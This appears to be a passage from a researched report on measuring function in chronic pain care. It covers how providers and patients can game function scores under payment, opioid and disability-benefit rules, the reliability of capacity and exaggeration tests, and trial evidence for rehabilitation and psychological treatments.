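| Patient selection | A clinic turns away people it expects to do badly | Adjusting payment and results for how ill patients are |
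| Coaching | Staff encourage a patient to describe her worst day before treatment and her best day after it | Having someone outside the clinic give the questionnaire, with fixed instructions |
| Missing data | Staff don't chase patients who did badly | Counting missing patients as failures, high completeness rules |

MedPAC's proposals mostly address **false recording**. An auditor can compare the score with the therapist's notes, or a second assessor can examine the patient alongside the provider's own staff. MedPAC also considered making the first provider's discharge score serve as the next one's admission score. The first provider benefits if the score is too high and the next if it is too low, so each would have a reason to challenge the other, though somebody would have to settle many disputes. Another idea was to have the hospital score patients before they leave for post-acute care.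 But most post-acute patients don't come from a hospital, and some hospitals own the facility that would profit from a low score.

Asking patients to rate their own function means providers don't determine the scores, but many people in post-acute care are too ill or confused to answer reliably. Most pain patients can answer for themselves, so pain clinics are more likely to face the other three problems.

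Even when every score is accurate, providers can select patients who are easier to treat. The usual remedy is to pay more for harder patients or to expect less improvement from them. Both require a record of how ill patients are, which the provider usually supplies and could falsify. Garrett's team ran into this problem, because a better adjustment for function would reduce selection but make false recording more profitable.

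**Coaching** is the hardest to define, because good psychological treatment can also change a patient's answers before it changes what she does. Influencing her answers becomes gaming when staff care about the answers and not about what she does. Checking the forms won't reveal this, since the patient really did tick those boxes. An auditor would learn more by comparing the answers with a measure that earns the clinic no money. In ACCESS, that could be the question about overall change. If a clinic's disability scores improve much more than its patients say they have improved overall, CMS has a reason to look closer. A sample of timed walks or step counts would be a stronger check but would cost more.

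**Missing data** has the simplest remedy, which is to count missing patients as failures. But this penalises clinics whose patients move often, have no reliable phone or struggle with English, which gives those clinics a reason to avoid such patients. A payer could reduce the harm by paying for interpreters and follow-up calls.

If these checks fail, Medicare can cut payment rates for all providers. Suppose recorded disability rises enough to increase payments by 5%, although patients are no more disabled than before. A cut of about 5% would return total spending to its earlier level. MedPAC expects such cuts to be needed regularly, as they already are for hospitals and private Medicare plans. The cuts protect the budget, but they also lower payments to providers that scored their patients honestly and never received the increase.

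## When treatment or benefits depend on a patient's function

Patients, like clinics, can have something to gain from a function score, since they can lose a prescription or an income because of one. A patient gains by reporting improvement if her doctor renews a drug only when she functions better, but by reporting limits if an insurer pays her only while she can't work. Some people face both rules at once.

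### One patient, two rules

Isabel, an invented patient, is a hospital cook who hurt her back and stopped work two years ago. She takes an opioid, which her clinic renews only if her pain rating and the total of her two interference ratings have each fallen by at least 30% since she started taking it. Her insurer pays her a monthly benefit for as long as she can't do her old job, which involves lifting 15 kg pans.

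| | Before the drug | Honest answer now | Answer that keeps the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pain | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Interference with enjoyment | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Interference with activity | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fall in pain | | 25% | 38% |
| Fall in interference | | 21% | 36% |

The drug has helped Isabel, but not enough to meet the rule for continuing it. If she takes one point off each answer, she keeps the drug, and no doctor could detect the change because measurement error can easily shift a PEG score by a point. In the same month, her insurer sends a form with similar questions, on which a 7 supports her claim better than a 5. If she answers both forms honestly, she may lose the drug because she hasn't improved enough, and her improvement may also weaken her claim.

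If the clinic and the insurer compared a patient's reports, this would partly discourage the patient from overstating function to keep a treatment or understating it to keep benefits. But an honest patient who saw the clinic in a good week and the insurer in a bad one would then appear to be lying.

Isabel's incentive at the clinic also changes over time. Before her first prescription, she benefited from rating her pain high, because a high rating made a prescription more likely and the 30% improvement easier to reach later.

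### Keeping an opioid prescription

The 30% improvement in pain and function that Dowell and colleagues cite is guidance, and clinicians don't have to stop the drug if a patient improves by only 29%. But the threshold is easy to copy into a clinic's policy or an insurer's approval form, and patients then have to meet it to stay on the drug.

Some clinics collect much more than a PEG score. *The World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule-2.0 (WHODAS 2.0)* (Wawrzyniak, Finkelman and colleagues, 2019) describes a pain centre near Boston that spent two and a half hours assessing each candidate for long-term opioid treatment. Staff recorded the patient's functional goals, tested urine, checked prescription records and gave out questionnaires on disability, mood and the risk of opioid misuse. Among 109 patients, those who reported more disability also scored higher for misuse risk,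 with correlations of about 0.5 on two of the three risk measures. Distress could explain this, but so could caution, since patients who want to look like good candidates have a reason to play down both their disability and their misuse risk. The study had no outside measure of function to distinguish between these explanations.

Doctors also have to ask whether patients crave their medication or take more than the prescribed dose, and a patient who honestly says yes could lose her prescription. *Predicting Positive and Negative Symptom Exaggeration in Chronic Pain Patients* (Eder, 2014) reports on four psychologists who studied this kind of "faking good" and found little earlier research. They asked 50 patients to make themselves look slightly better than they were. A formula based on defensiveness and pain scores then correctly predicted who was faking 83% of the time. But patients told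 to fake may answer differently from patients trying to keep a prescription.

Interviews with patients don't settle the matter. In *Perspectives of pain specialists, patients, and family members on long-term opioid use*, patients said that opioids relieved their pain and helped with daily activities, and they reported no harm. Ljungvall, Rhodin and colleagues (2020), in *My life is under control with these medications*, interviewed ten people who took opioids for severe pain and had stayed at work. These accounts may be true, but a patient who feared losing the drug would probably say much the same.

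Patients whose opioids depend on their function have an obvious incentive to overstate it, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Researchers could test this by having patients fill in the PEG twice in one week, once for the prescriber and once for a researcher who promises not to share it. If patients consistently reported better scores to the prescriber, the most likely reason would be the rule tying their prescription to function.

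Many patients stop taking an unhelpful opioid without a rule requiring it. *Effectiveness of long-term opioid therapy among chronic non-cancer pain patients* followed 893 people at three pain clinics in Quebec for a year. Of those who newly started an opioid, more than 60% stopped, mainly because of side effects or too little relief. Of those who stayed on opioids, only a little over 20% improved meaningfully in pain intensity and interference. Anyone already taking opioids at the first questionnaire may have improved before the study began, but a strict 30% rule could still have put most of these patients' prescriptions at risk. The low rate of improvement is a reason to doubt that the drugs helped much, but it also suggests that many patients would have a motive to answer inaccurately to keep their prescriptions.

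### Functional capacity evaluations

An insurer that doubts Isabel's form can send her for a functional capacity evaluation, in which a physiotherapist or similar professional watches her do tasks like those at work. She may have to lift, carry, kneel, work with her arms overhead, walk and climb stairs. *Central Sensitisation and functioning in patients with chronic low back pain* describes a typical lifting test, in which the patient repeatedly moves a crate from a waist-high shelf to the floor and back while the evaluator adds weight. The test ends when she completes it, when she decides to stop, when her heart rate reaches 85% of its maximum or when more weight would be unsafe.

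The evaluator then compares the results with the demands of a job. In some systems, the evaluator assumes that the patient could lift a weight for up to a third of the working day if it takes maximum effort, and for more than two thirds of the day if it takes light to moderate effort.

These conclusions hold only if she tried as hard as she safely could. The evaluator judges this from visible signs of strain and records "submaximal effort" if she stops before showing enough of them. *Reliability of Clinician Rated Physical Effort Determination During Functional Capacity Evaluation* (Trippolini, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2013) tested how consistent such judgements are. Twenty-one Swiss physiotherapists watched 18 silent videos of four patients with back or neck pain, then watched them again ten months later.

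Kappa is the usual measure of agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When physiotherapists judged whether or not effort was submaximal, kappa was 0.68 in the first session and 0.77 in the second. When they rated effort on a finer scale, it was 0.51 in the first and 0.72 in the second. Agreement varied widely between tasks, and only 46% of the results met the researchers' standard for acceptable reliability.

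Physiotherapists also changed their own verdicts. In the first session, they gave 108 verdicts of submaximal effort on videos they later judged again. They reversed 23 of these, or about one in five. Some reversals may have been corrections, because the physiotherapists had gained experience in between, but a claimant could already have lost her benefit after the first verdict.

The weight a patient lifts is a steadier measure. The back pain protocol cites reliability of 0.81 when patients repeat the lifting test and 0.76 between evaluators. It is harder to tell why a patient stopped. Patients may stop because of pain or fear of injury, the latter being the focus of *Predictive Value of the Fear-Avoidance Model on Functional Capacity Evaluation*. Nearly half of the Swiss physiotherapists said the patient's pain behaviour made two of the carrying videos hard to judge. Yet Trippolini and colleagues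 note that some people who use these reports take submaximal effort to mean the patient is unmotivated.

Suppose Isabel's job requires her to lift 15 kg pans, but she can lift only 10 kg. She worries that she will lose the benefit if she performs well, so she stops at 6 kg. The evaluator notices and writes "submaximal effort", and the insurer stops paying. Isabel would have qualified if she had tried her hardest, because she still couldn't have lifted the pans.

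Some evaluators look for inconsistency instead, on the theory that people find it hard to fake the same weakness twice. The patient squeezes a grip meter several times, and the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the readings by their average to get the coefficient of variation. Readings of 38, 40 and 42 kg give 5%, while readings of 8, 10 and 12 kg give 20% even though they are equally spread out, so a patient whose grip is really weak can seem to be faking. *Comparing Statistics and Machine Learning to Detect Insincere Grip Force Testing* describes this and other common grip tests as giving only minimal hints of poor effort.

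*The evolving role of physiotherapists in pre-employment screening for workplace injury prevention* cites a review of 28 work-related assessments, which found that none had moderate to good validity in every respect. Companies own most of the methods used in functional capacity evaluations, and researchers can't examine the procedures unless they have trained in them.

Steven George, a professor of orthopaedic surgery at Duke University, went further at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Methods and Metrics for Chronic Pain Assessment in Adults and Children* (2025). He said the science behind using these evaluations to determine how much pain affects a person's performance is dubious. He also said that the evidence supports self-report for assessing pain, and that measures of interference may be relevant to disability decisions. Carole Tucker of the University of Texas Medical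 Branch would also give patients' reports more weight than observers', though she finds performance tests helpful.

His criticism of the evaluations is stronger than his case for replacing them with self-report. Clarke, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain due to assessed exaggeration*, point out that common pain scales and questionnaires lack formal validation for legal disputes. The PEG's developers tested it on people answering researchers, while Isabel would be answering the company that pays her.

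### Tests for exaggeration

In a disputed claim, the insurer or employer may pay for an "independent medical evaluation" by a clinician who doesn't treat the patient. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* (Darzi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Norwegian trial in which independent assessors recommended less sick leave than the patient's own doctor in 29% of cases and more in 3%. It also cites a review in which the median agreement between experts on whether the same person could work was only 0.45.

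Validity tests are meant to make these assessments less subjective. A performance validity test looks like a memory test but is so easy that people with real difficulties usually pass. In one such test, patients see ten common word pairs and fail if they later recognise less than 85% of them. Other validity tests include questions about implausible symptoms, such as whether certain sounds affect the person's memory.

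Darzi's team found 44 studies of people attending independent evaluations, and the share judged to be exaggerating ranged from 17% to 67%. Only 11 of the 46 groups studied had chronic pain, and most of the others had brain injuries. Exaggeration was more common in studies with more women (47%) than in studies with fewer women (31%). The team concluded that exaggeration may occur in almost half of women and a third of men, but that doesn't follow, because these figures aren't separate rates for women and men.

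Clarke and colleagues dispute the chronic pain results more fundamentally. All 11 studies came from the same group of researchers, who drew most of their patients from the records of one psychology practice in the south-eastern United States. Two of the studies appear to use the same 772 referrals, so some patients may count more than once, although Darzi's team says that no groups overlapped. Ten of the studies also used criteria for malingering (deliberate faking for gain) that the researchers had devised themselves. Under these criteria, pain across the whole body in a patient with one small disc bulge can count as evidence of malingering, even though it can occur in genuine chronic pain.

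The prospect of financial benefits seems to affect how patients perform on tests. *A unifying theory for cognitive abnormalities in functional neurological disorders* cites a study of fibromyalgia, a condition with widespread pain, in which 35% of patients receiving or seeking benefits failed validity testing, compared with 4% of the rest. But people who seek benefits may also be more ill, and the patients who did badly had more prominent cognitive symptoms.

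For *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain*, Smith, Monaci and van den Broek (2025) gave 75 British pain patients a questionnaire that includes implausible complaints. About 36% reported too many implausible physical symptoms, 33% too many emotional ones and 19% too many cognitive ones. For emotional symptoms, the share was 48% among people on disability benefits or in litigation and 24% among the others. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for pain severity.

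This doesn't clear the claimants of exaggerating, because the patients rated their own pain. If someone exaggerates on both questionnaires, controlling for one can hide the exaggeration on the other. The study was also small. But many patients gave implausible answers even though nobody's benefits depended on them, so deliberate cheating seems unlikely to explain all of those answers.

Covert filming gives more direct evidence. *Neuropathic Pain Syndrome Displayed by Malingerers* cites a study of 50 people claiming compensation for muscle or joint pain. Video showed that 20% of them were malingering, though with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

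Even a good test gives many false alarms if few people are faking. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, report that well-researched performance tests detect about 69% of invalid results and wrongly fail about 10% of people whose results are valid. For 1,000 people, that means:

| People whose results are really invalid | Correct failures | False alarms | Share of failures that are correct |
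|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 90 | 43% |
| 300 | 207 | 70 | 75% |
| 500 | 345 | 50 | 87% |

If 100 people have invalid results, 159 fail, or about 16%. *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures* reports that Roor's team found the same average failure rate among ordinary clinical patients. At a clinic with that rate, most failures could therefore be false alarms.

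Even an accurate failing result shows only that the person did worse on a memory test than she could have. It doesn't show that she lied about her back or that she can work. Clarke and colleagues stress that exaggeration and real disability can occur together, as they do in Isabel's case.

### Honest answers that mislead

Patients can also mislead an assessor without meaning to. Clarke and colleagues describe people who emphasise their suffering because doctors and officials have disbelieved them before. They want the assessor to take them seriously, but on a form their emphasis can look the same as exaggerating for money.

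Shame often leads patients to understate their limitations. Deb Constien, who has had rheumatoid arthritis since she was 13, told the National Academies workshop that shame keeps people from claiming disability insurance and makes them reluctant to take the lift or use a disabled parking permit. A stoical man may tell an assessor that he manages fine because he has said so to everyone for years. Assessors use validity tests to detect exaggeration, and insurers have little reason to check whether a claimant has understated his limitations.

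Wanting to make a good impression can shift some of a patient's answers one way and others the opposite way. Eder describes a study in which patients who tried to present themselves well reported less depression and anxiety but more pain and disability.

People also prepare for reviews. A man who has promised his clinic that he will be more active may clean the house and walk to the shops the day before his appointment, then spend the weekend in bed. His report is true, but it gives a poor idea of his usual week. A woman who rests for two days so that she can sit through a benefits interview may look much fitter than she is.

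Finally, people's standards change. Constien plans every movement and hands some tasks to others, and someone who has lived like that for decades may report little difficulty with the tasks she still does. Claiming a benefit may have the opposite effect. In Wawrzyniak's study, patients whose work status was "disabled" reported more disability than employed or retired patients. The obvious explanation is that they were more disabled, but Wawrzyniak and colleagues suggest that applying for disability income may itself lead people to see themselves as worse off. Someone who spends months listing what she can't do for a claim might well start to think of herself as less able.

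### The cost of being wrong

If an insurer wrongly disbelieves Isabel, she loses her income and perhaps her trust in doctors. Smith and colleagues also cite evidence that questioning patients' honesty can maintain or increase their pain and disability. If the insurer wrongly believes someone who could work, it loses money that could have gone to others. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* cites medical and legal costs of over $5 billion a year for malingering of all kinds, but any such total depends on how many people malinger, which nobody knows.

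If cutting off a disabled person does three times as much harm as paying someone who could work, it makes sense to stop a benefit only when there is more than a 75% chance that the person can work. A failed validity test can't establish that on its own. Even if 30% of claimants gave invalid results, only about 75% of the people who failed would have been correctly flagged, and some of those would be exaggerating a real disability. After a failure, it makes sense to check work records, interview the claimant again or repeat the physical tests before deciding whether to stop the benefit.

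Deception about an opioid causes different harms. If Isabel overstates her progress, she may harm herself most, by continuing to take a risky drug that may be doing little for her. Some patients also sell their pills, which puts other people at risk. But a doctor who wrongly disbelieves her may take away a drug that keeps her functioning, and stopping it suddenly can cause withdrawal.

In both cases, it would help if she had less to lose by being honest. Her clinic could treat a 23% improvement as a reason to discuss the drug rather than as a failed test, and promise that any reduction will be gradual and come with other treatment. Her insurer could let her try lighter kitchen work two mornings a week without losing the benefit if she has to stop. The insurer would also learn more about what she can do from a month of this work than from an afternoon test with a crate.

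## Whether patients do better

Suppose a clinic hires a physiotherapist and a psychologist in the same month that it replaces its 0–10 pain rating with the PEG. A year later, its patients are more active. The new staff could account for all of the improvement, so the clinic can't conclude that its new focus on function helped.

Many researchers have tested treatments designed to improve function. Far fewer have kept the treatment the same and changed only the target or the assessment form. Supporters of treating by function sometimes use evidence for function-improving treatments to argue for changing the target or the form. But if a rehabilitation programme works, that's a reason to offer it, even in a clinic that records only pain ratings.

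### Team care and talking treatments

The Cochrane review *Multidisciplinary biopsychosocial rehabilitation for chronic low back pain* (Kamper, Apeldoorn and colleagues, 2015) pooled 41 trials with 6,858 participants. In the long term, people who had team rehabilitation rated their pain about 0.5 points lower on a 10-point scale than people who had usual care. They also scored about 1.5 points better on the 24-point Roland disability questionnaire, but were no more likely to be at work. Compared with physical treatment alone, team rehabilitation did improve the odds of being at work, based on moderate-quality evidence.

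Williams, Fisher and colleagues (2020) reviewed 75 trials in *Psychological therapies for the management of chronic pain (excluding headache) in adults*. Most tested cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts about pain and practise ways of coping with it. At the end of treatment, CBT had a standardised effect of 0.22 on pain and 0.32 on disability compared with usual care. On the scales Kamper's team used, that is roughly half a point of pain and two points of disability. The effects were smaller when CBT was compared with other active treatments, at 0.09 for pain and 0.12 for disability.

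Saragiotto and colleagues found that back pain treatments in general changed pain more than disability. CBT seems to change disability more than pain, as Ballantyne and Sullivan would expect, but the difference is small. Both effects are also modest, and a patient would probably not notice pain falling from 6 to 5.5.

### Cognitive functional therapy

Some newer treatments have done better. In cognitive functional therapy, a physiotherapist works individually with a patient on the beliefs, fears and habits that keep back pain disabling. A patient who has avoided bending for years might practise it in the clinic until she feels confident doing it again.

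The RESTORE trial, reported in *Cognitive functional therapy with or without movement sensor biofeedback versus usual care* (2023), took place in 20 Australian physiotherapy clinics. The team randomly assigned 492 adults with at least moderate activity limits to cognitive functional therapy, the same therapy plus feedback from movement sensors, or usual care. The therapy consisted of up to seven sessions over 12 weeks and a booster at 26 weeks. Usual care could include physiotherapy, massage, medicines, injections or surgery, according to PEDro, a database of physiotherapy research.

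At 13 weeks, both therapy groups scored 4.6 points better on the Roland questionnaire than the usual-care group, about three times the long-term difference in the Cochrane review of team care. The difference was similar after a year, and the sensors added no measurable benefit.

Hancock, Smith and colleagues (2025) presented the three-year results at a conference in Sydney, under the same title. Disability scores were still 3.5 points better with the therapy alone than with usual care, and 4.1 points better with the therapy plus sensors. Pain scores were 1.0 and 1.5 points lower, respectively. Patients also got a fair amount of lasting pain relief, although reducing pain intensity isn't the therapy's main aim.

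Only 312 of the original 492 people (63%) completed the three-year follow-up, and those who did well may have been more willing to reply. If the therapy was no longer helping the other 180 by then, and each group lost the same share of people, the average benefit would fall to about 2.2 points for the therapy alone and 2.6 with sensors. That is still more than team care achieved in the Cochrane review.

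A more serious weakness is that the patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own disability. Some of those in usual care had presumably hoped for the new therapy, and disappointment could have affected their answers. Disappointment is unlikely to have lasted three years, but it could explain part of the early difference, and the trial had no timed walk or step count to rule that out.

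### Remote CBT for high-impact pain

RESTORE needed physiotherapists with time to see each patient individually. DeBar, Mayhew and colleagues (2025), in *Telehealth and Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy-Based Treatments for High-Impact Chronic Pain*, tested treatments that are much easier to supply. They randomly assigned 2,331 people with high-impact musculoskeletal pain from four American health systems to three groups. One had eight CBT sessions with a health coach by phone or video, another worked alone through eight sessions of an online program, painTRAINER, and the third had usual care and a printed guide. To be eligible, people also needed PEG ratings that added up to at least 12, according to ConsultantLive's *Remote CBT for Chronic Pain Shows Modest but Lasting Benefits*.

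The main outcome was a fall of at least 30% in a "pain severity" score after three months. The score combined questions on how intense the pain was and how much it interfered with daily life, so a patient could count as a success with little change in how much she hurt.

| Group | Improved by at least 30% at three months | Patients treated for one extra success |
|---|---|---|
| Health coach | 32.0% | 9 |
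| Online program | 26.6% | 17 |
| Usual care | 20.8% | |

Two thirds of the people with a coach didn't reach the threshold, and a fifth of those in usual care reached it without either program. Part of the improvement in usual care was probably natural recovery, since people had to be doing badly to enter the trial.

Both programs still beat usual care on pain and measures of function after six and twelve months, but by then the coach had no advantage over the online program. DeBar and colleagues call the benefits modest, which seems right for the average patient, though the benefit may have been large for the one in nine who improved because of the coach.

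### A programme built around patients' goals

The closest thing to a trial of functional goals comes from the VA, which Congress required in 2016 to offer its "Whole Health" approach to veterans with chronic pain. *The Veteran Affairs' Whole Health Approach for Chronic Pain Management* (Seal, Morasco and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of the approach, with 764 veterans at six VA health systems.

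Each veteran in the Whole Health group had a doctor or nurse practitioner, a second clinician who offered care without drugs, and a coach. Together they planned treatment around goals that fitted what the veteran valued in life. A second group received CBT, and a much smaller third group of 82 received usual care. The main outcome was the BPI interference score after a year. The researchers considered 1.0 point the smallest difference that matters on this score.

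| Group | Interference at start | After 12 months | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Health team | 6.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| CBT | 6.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Usual care | 6.4 | 5.7 | 0.7 |

The decreases in scores are based on the unrounded scores in U.S. Medicine, a publication for federal health staff. After statistical adjustment, the Whole Health group did 0.58 points better than the CBT group and 0.77 points better than the usual care group. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but both are smaller than 1.0 point.

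An average of 0.77 could mean that every veteran improved by an amount too small to notice, or that about one in five improved by 4 points more than they would have otherwise and the rest got nothing extra. The published averages don't show which is closer to the truth, but a count of responders in each group would help.

CBT was only 0.19 of a point better than usual care. But because so few veterans received usual care, the true benefit could be as large as 0.89, and the result doesn't contradict the larger trial of remote CBT.

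The Whole Health result also doesn't show that the goals caused the improvement. The veterans in that group had a team for a year and used more yoga, physical therapy and acupuncture, while those in the CBT group had seven group sessions. A team that gave the same attention and treatments to lower pain scores might have done just as well. U.S. Medicine reports that none of the trial's secondary outcomes differed significantly between Whole Health and CBT. The clinicians and veterans also knew which treatment each veteran was getting, and few eligible veterans joined.

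The same article describes a 2025 study of 53,412 veterans. Among those who began Whole Health services or therapies such as massage and acupuncture, the use of invasive pain procedures fell by 42% at three months and was 22% lower in the longer term. But these veterans had chosen the services, and they may already have wanted fewer injections.

### Treatments that aim at the pain itself

Pain reprocessing therapy aims to end pain, while most psychological treatments teach people to live better with it. It is based on the theory that in many people with chronic back pain, the brain produces a false alarm after any injury has healed. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms* contrasts its goal of full recovery with the goals of related therapies that mainly try to reduce disability or pain's interference with daily life.

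*Effect of Pain Reprocessing Therapy vs Placebo and Usual Care* (Ashar, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) tested the therapy on 151 people in Colorado who had had back pain for ten years on average. A doctor first assessed whether each patient's pain was likely to come from the brain or the back. Twenty patients in the therapy group already had spinal scans, and every scan showed at least one abnormality, which the doctor judged not to be causing the pain. Patients in this group then had eight hours of therapy over four weeks. The therapist presented evidence that the pain was not dangerous and had patients reconsider their sensations while sitting still or making movements they feared.

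A sympathetic doctor gave the placebo group a saline injection in the back, which the patients knew contained no drug. The usual care group carried on as before.

| | Therapy | Placebo | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at start (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Pain after treatment | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Pain at one year | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Oswestry disability at start (%) | 23.7 | 23.1 | 23.3 |
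| Disability after treatment | 10.1 | 19.0 | 20.7 |
| Disability at one year | 11.2 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Pain of 0 or 1 after treatment | 66% | 20% | 10% |

The percentages in the last row count everyone who dropped out as a failure. Of the 45 people who started the therapy, 73% became free or nearly free of pain.

These are big effects for chronic pain, and they matter for the argument about goals because disability also fell, by about 9 points more than with placebo and 11 points more than with usual care. The ACCESS model's target for back pain is 8 points, so a therapy meant to remove pain also met a reasonable standard for improving function. This trial does not fit Ballantyne and Sullivan's claim that good care mainly reduces disability.

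It is too early to expect such results in an ordinary clinic. These patients began with mild to moderate pain and little disability, and most were white graduates. Two therapists with long experience of the method delivered all the sessions, and one, Alan Gordon, founded a centre that offers pain therapy. In an interview for *Pain Reprocessing Therapy Reduces Chronic Back Pain for Years, Study Finds* (Behounek, 2026), Yoni Ashar acknowledged that the patients were too alike and that the control group could have been better.

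Scimex's *Pain reprocessing therapy could help those with mild chronic back pain* reports that after five years, more than half of the therapy group were still free or nearly free of pain, compared with 26% of the placebo group and 36% of the usual care group. The usual care figure had more than tripled since the end of treatment, which narrowed the therapy's advantage over usual care, though it was still considerable. Some people in the usual care group may have recovered naturally, and the researchers had given them a workbook and access to a website on chronic pain after the first results were in. Scimex also lists the researchers' interests, which include fees for training clinicians in the therapy and roles at companies that sell pain programs.

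Ashar told Behounek in March 2026 that a second trial was "looking great" but not yet published. A separate trial will compare pain reprocessing therapy with CBT and usual care in 360 veterans, who are likely to be a harder test than Colorado graduates. Clinical Trials Finder's *Psychological Options for Wellness and Recovery (POWeR) Trial for Veterans* gives its start date as 27 March 2026.

In another treatment of this kind, emotional awareness and expression therapy, people confront trauma and emotional conflict that may be contributing to their pain. In *Emotional Awareness and Expression Therapy vs Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain*, Yarns and colleagues (2024) compared it with CBT in older veterans. Each treatment had ten groups of about six veterans. The comparison was fairer than most because both treatments took the same number of hours, staff presented both as effective,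 and the veterans didn't know what the researchers expected. UCLA Health reports that 63% of the veterans in the new therapy had at least 30% less pain at the end of treatment, compared with 17% in CBT.

The 17% figure for CBT in the veterans' trial is suspiciously low, since 21% of people in DeBar's trial improved that much without any CBT. The comparison is rough because the trials used different scores and different patients, but the CBT groups in the veterans' trial may have done unusually badly, which would make the rival treatment look better by comparison. Therapists also delivered only the treatment they specialised in, so some of the gap could be due to the rival treatment having better therapists.

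### Would a patient notice?

Set beside each other as differences from usual care, the treatments with results for both outcomes look like this:

| Treatment | When | Less pain (0–10) | Less disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team rehabilitation (Cochrane review) | Long term | 0.5 | 1.5 of 24 points (Roland) |
| Cognitive functional therapy | Three years | 1.0 to 1.5 | 3.5 to 4.1 of 24 points (Roland) |
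| Pain reprocessing therapy | One year | 1.8 | 8 of 100 points (Oswestry) |

For pain reprocessing therapy, the figures compare how far each group improved, because the groups started at slightly different levels.

Few patients would notice a drop of half a point in pain or one and a half statements on the 24-item Roland checklist, but most would notice a drop of 1.8 points or four statements. From a starting pain score of 4.2, a 1.8-point drop is more than 40%, above the usual 30% threshold. A patient who ticks four fewer statements might no longer stay in bed more than usual, walk slowly, or rely on others for tasks she used to do herself.

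The first row covers dozens of programmes of varying quality, while each of the other rows covers a single trial run by people committed to the therapy. Effects often shrink when other teams repeat a trial.

The two stronger treatments have different aims, but both try to change what patients believe about their backs and get them to make movements they have been avoiding. In Ashar's trial, people whose fear of injury fell during treatment also tended to have less pain later, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Whether the patient stops being afraid to move may therefore matter more than whether the therapist calls the goal "function" or "relief".

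### When only the measure changes

A score helps a patient only if the clinician sees it, changes the treatment because of it, and chooses a treatment that works. Suppose a clinic adopts a function questionnaire and three in ten patients get better treatment as a result. If the better treatment helps them as much as the VA's Whole Health programme, which lowered pain interference by 0.77 points, the average improvement across all the clinic's patients would be about 0.23 points.

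In *Incorporating PROMIS Symptom Measures into Primary Care Practice*, Kroenke, Talib and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing clinicians their patients' symptom scores improves symptoms. 300 primary care patients rated their sleep, pain, anxiety, depression and energy, and clinicians saw the scores for a randomly chosen half. Three months later, overall symptom improvement did not differ significantly between the two groups.

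The trial suggests that a better form isn't enough by itself, but it couldn't have detected a benefit as small as the one in the example. With a standard deviation of 2.2 points, like the PEG's in Indianapolis, researchers would need nearly 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 points. The clinicians also received scores for five symptoms at once, without a particular treatment to offer. Patients might benefit more if the score came with a referral to a coach.

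### After a hospital replaces its pain scale

Supporters of new hospital pain scales hope for less opioid use, more satisfied patients and quicker recovery. Most hospitals that adopt a new scale introduce it everywhere at once. They can then compare patients only with those treated earlier, and other things have changed in the meantime.

Before-and-after comparisons of opioid prescribing can be badly misleading. The number of veterans with opioid prescriptions from the VA fell from 874,897 in 2012 to 288,820 in 2023, an average of nearly 10% a year, according to U.S. Medicine. The VA also introduced the Defense and Veterans Pain Rating Scale throughout its system, but it credits much of the fall to its opioid safety initiative and to a stepped approach that begins with exercise, sleep and relaxation. A VA hospital that adopted the scale midway through that period and compared the years on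 either side could have seen a drop of around 10% even if the scale had no effect.

A different problem with satisfaction scores is that they may reflect how much time nurses spend with patients. A nurse who asks how a patient slept and whether she can get to the bathroom spends longer with her than one who asks for a pain score. The patient may be grateful for the conversation even if her pain control hasn't changed. Her stay has improved, but the hospital could have had the same benefit by giving nurses more time.

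Rambachan's current work in San Francisco runs into these difficulties too. He and his colleagues argued for two function scales in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, and he told Myshko that hospitals outside the VA would probably have to train clinicians and update their record systems to use them. Since 2025, a separate Medicare measure has required hospitals to screen for mobility and frailty. If patients start getting out of bed sooner, the cause could be the scale, the training or the screening. Rambachan's evidence is a reason for hospitals to try the new scales, but it doesn't show that patients recover faster with them.

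Researchers have also developed a scale for adults in hospital with sickle cell disease. *Criterion validity of the functional status and pain assessment scale* compares its scores with pain ratings and length of stay. Staff often decide when to discharge these patients partly by their pain ratings, which can be hard to interpret in someone who is in pain every day at home. A function score could help with that decision. But even if patients with poor scores stay longer, that would show only that the score reflects how ill they are. To find out whether using the scale gets people home sooner or keeps them from coming back, a hospital would have to compare wards that use it with wards that don't.

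Hospitals could test at little extra cost whether patients do better with a new scale. If ten wards are due to adopt the scale over a year, the hospital can choose the order at random, so that in any month some wards have it and others don't. Staff can then compare opioid doses, time to first walk and readmissions between wards in the same month, when the same national trends affect all of them.

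### A trial of the target itself

The more important experiment would randomly assign patients with chronic pain to function targets or pain-intensity targets and offer both groups the same care. No research group appears to have published such a trial.

Assigning whole clinics would be best, because a doctor can't easily focus on function with one patient and pain scores with the next. At half the clinics, each patient would agree on a functional goal and review it at every visit. At the other half, the goal would be a 30% lower pain rating. Every clinic would have the same access to physiotherapy, psychologists and drugs. After a year, people from outside the clinics would measure every patient's pain, how much it interferes with daily life, walking and opioid dose.

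Such a trial would keep the available treatments the same but deliberately let the choice of treatment vary. Ballantyne and Sullivan object that intensity targets push doctors towards opioids, and fixing every prescription would remove that effect. A trial with fixed treatments would test only whether having a functional goal motivates people.

Patients may well do better when treatment is guided by function instead of pain scores. In the National Academies' *Exploring the Treatment and Management of Chronic Pain* (2025), the physical therapist Julie Fritz said that tailoring exercise to patients' own goals can make them more motivated and more likely to keep it up. She thinks the specific exercise may matter less than having a plan the patient can stick to. Less pain is also a goal patients have, but it doesn't specify what to do on a given day.

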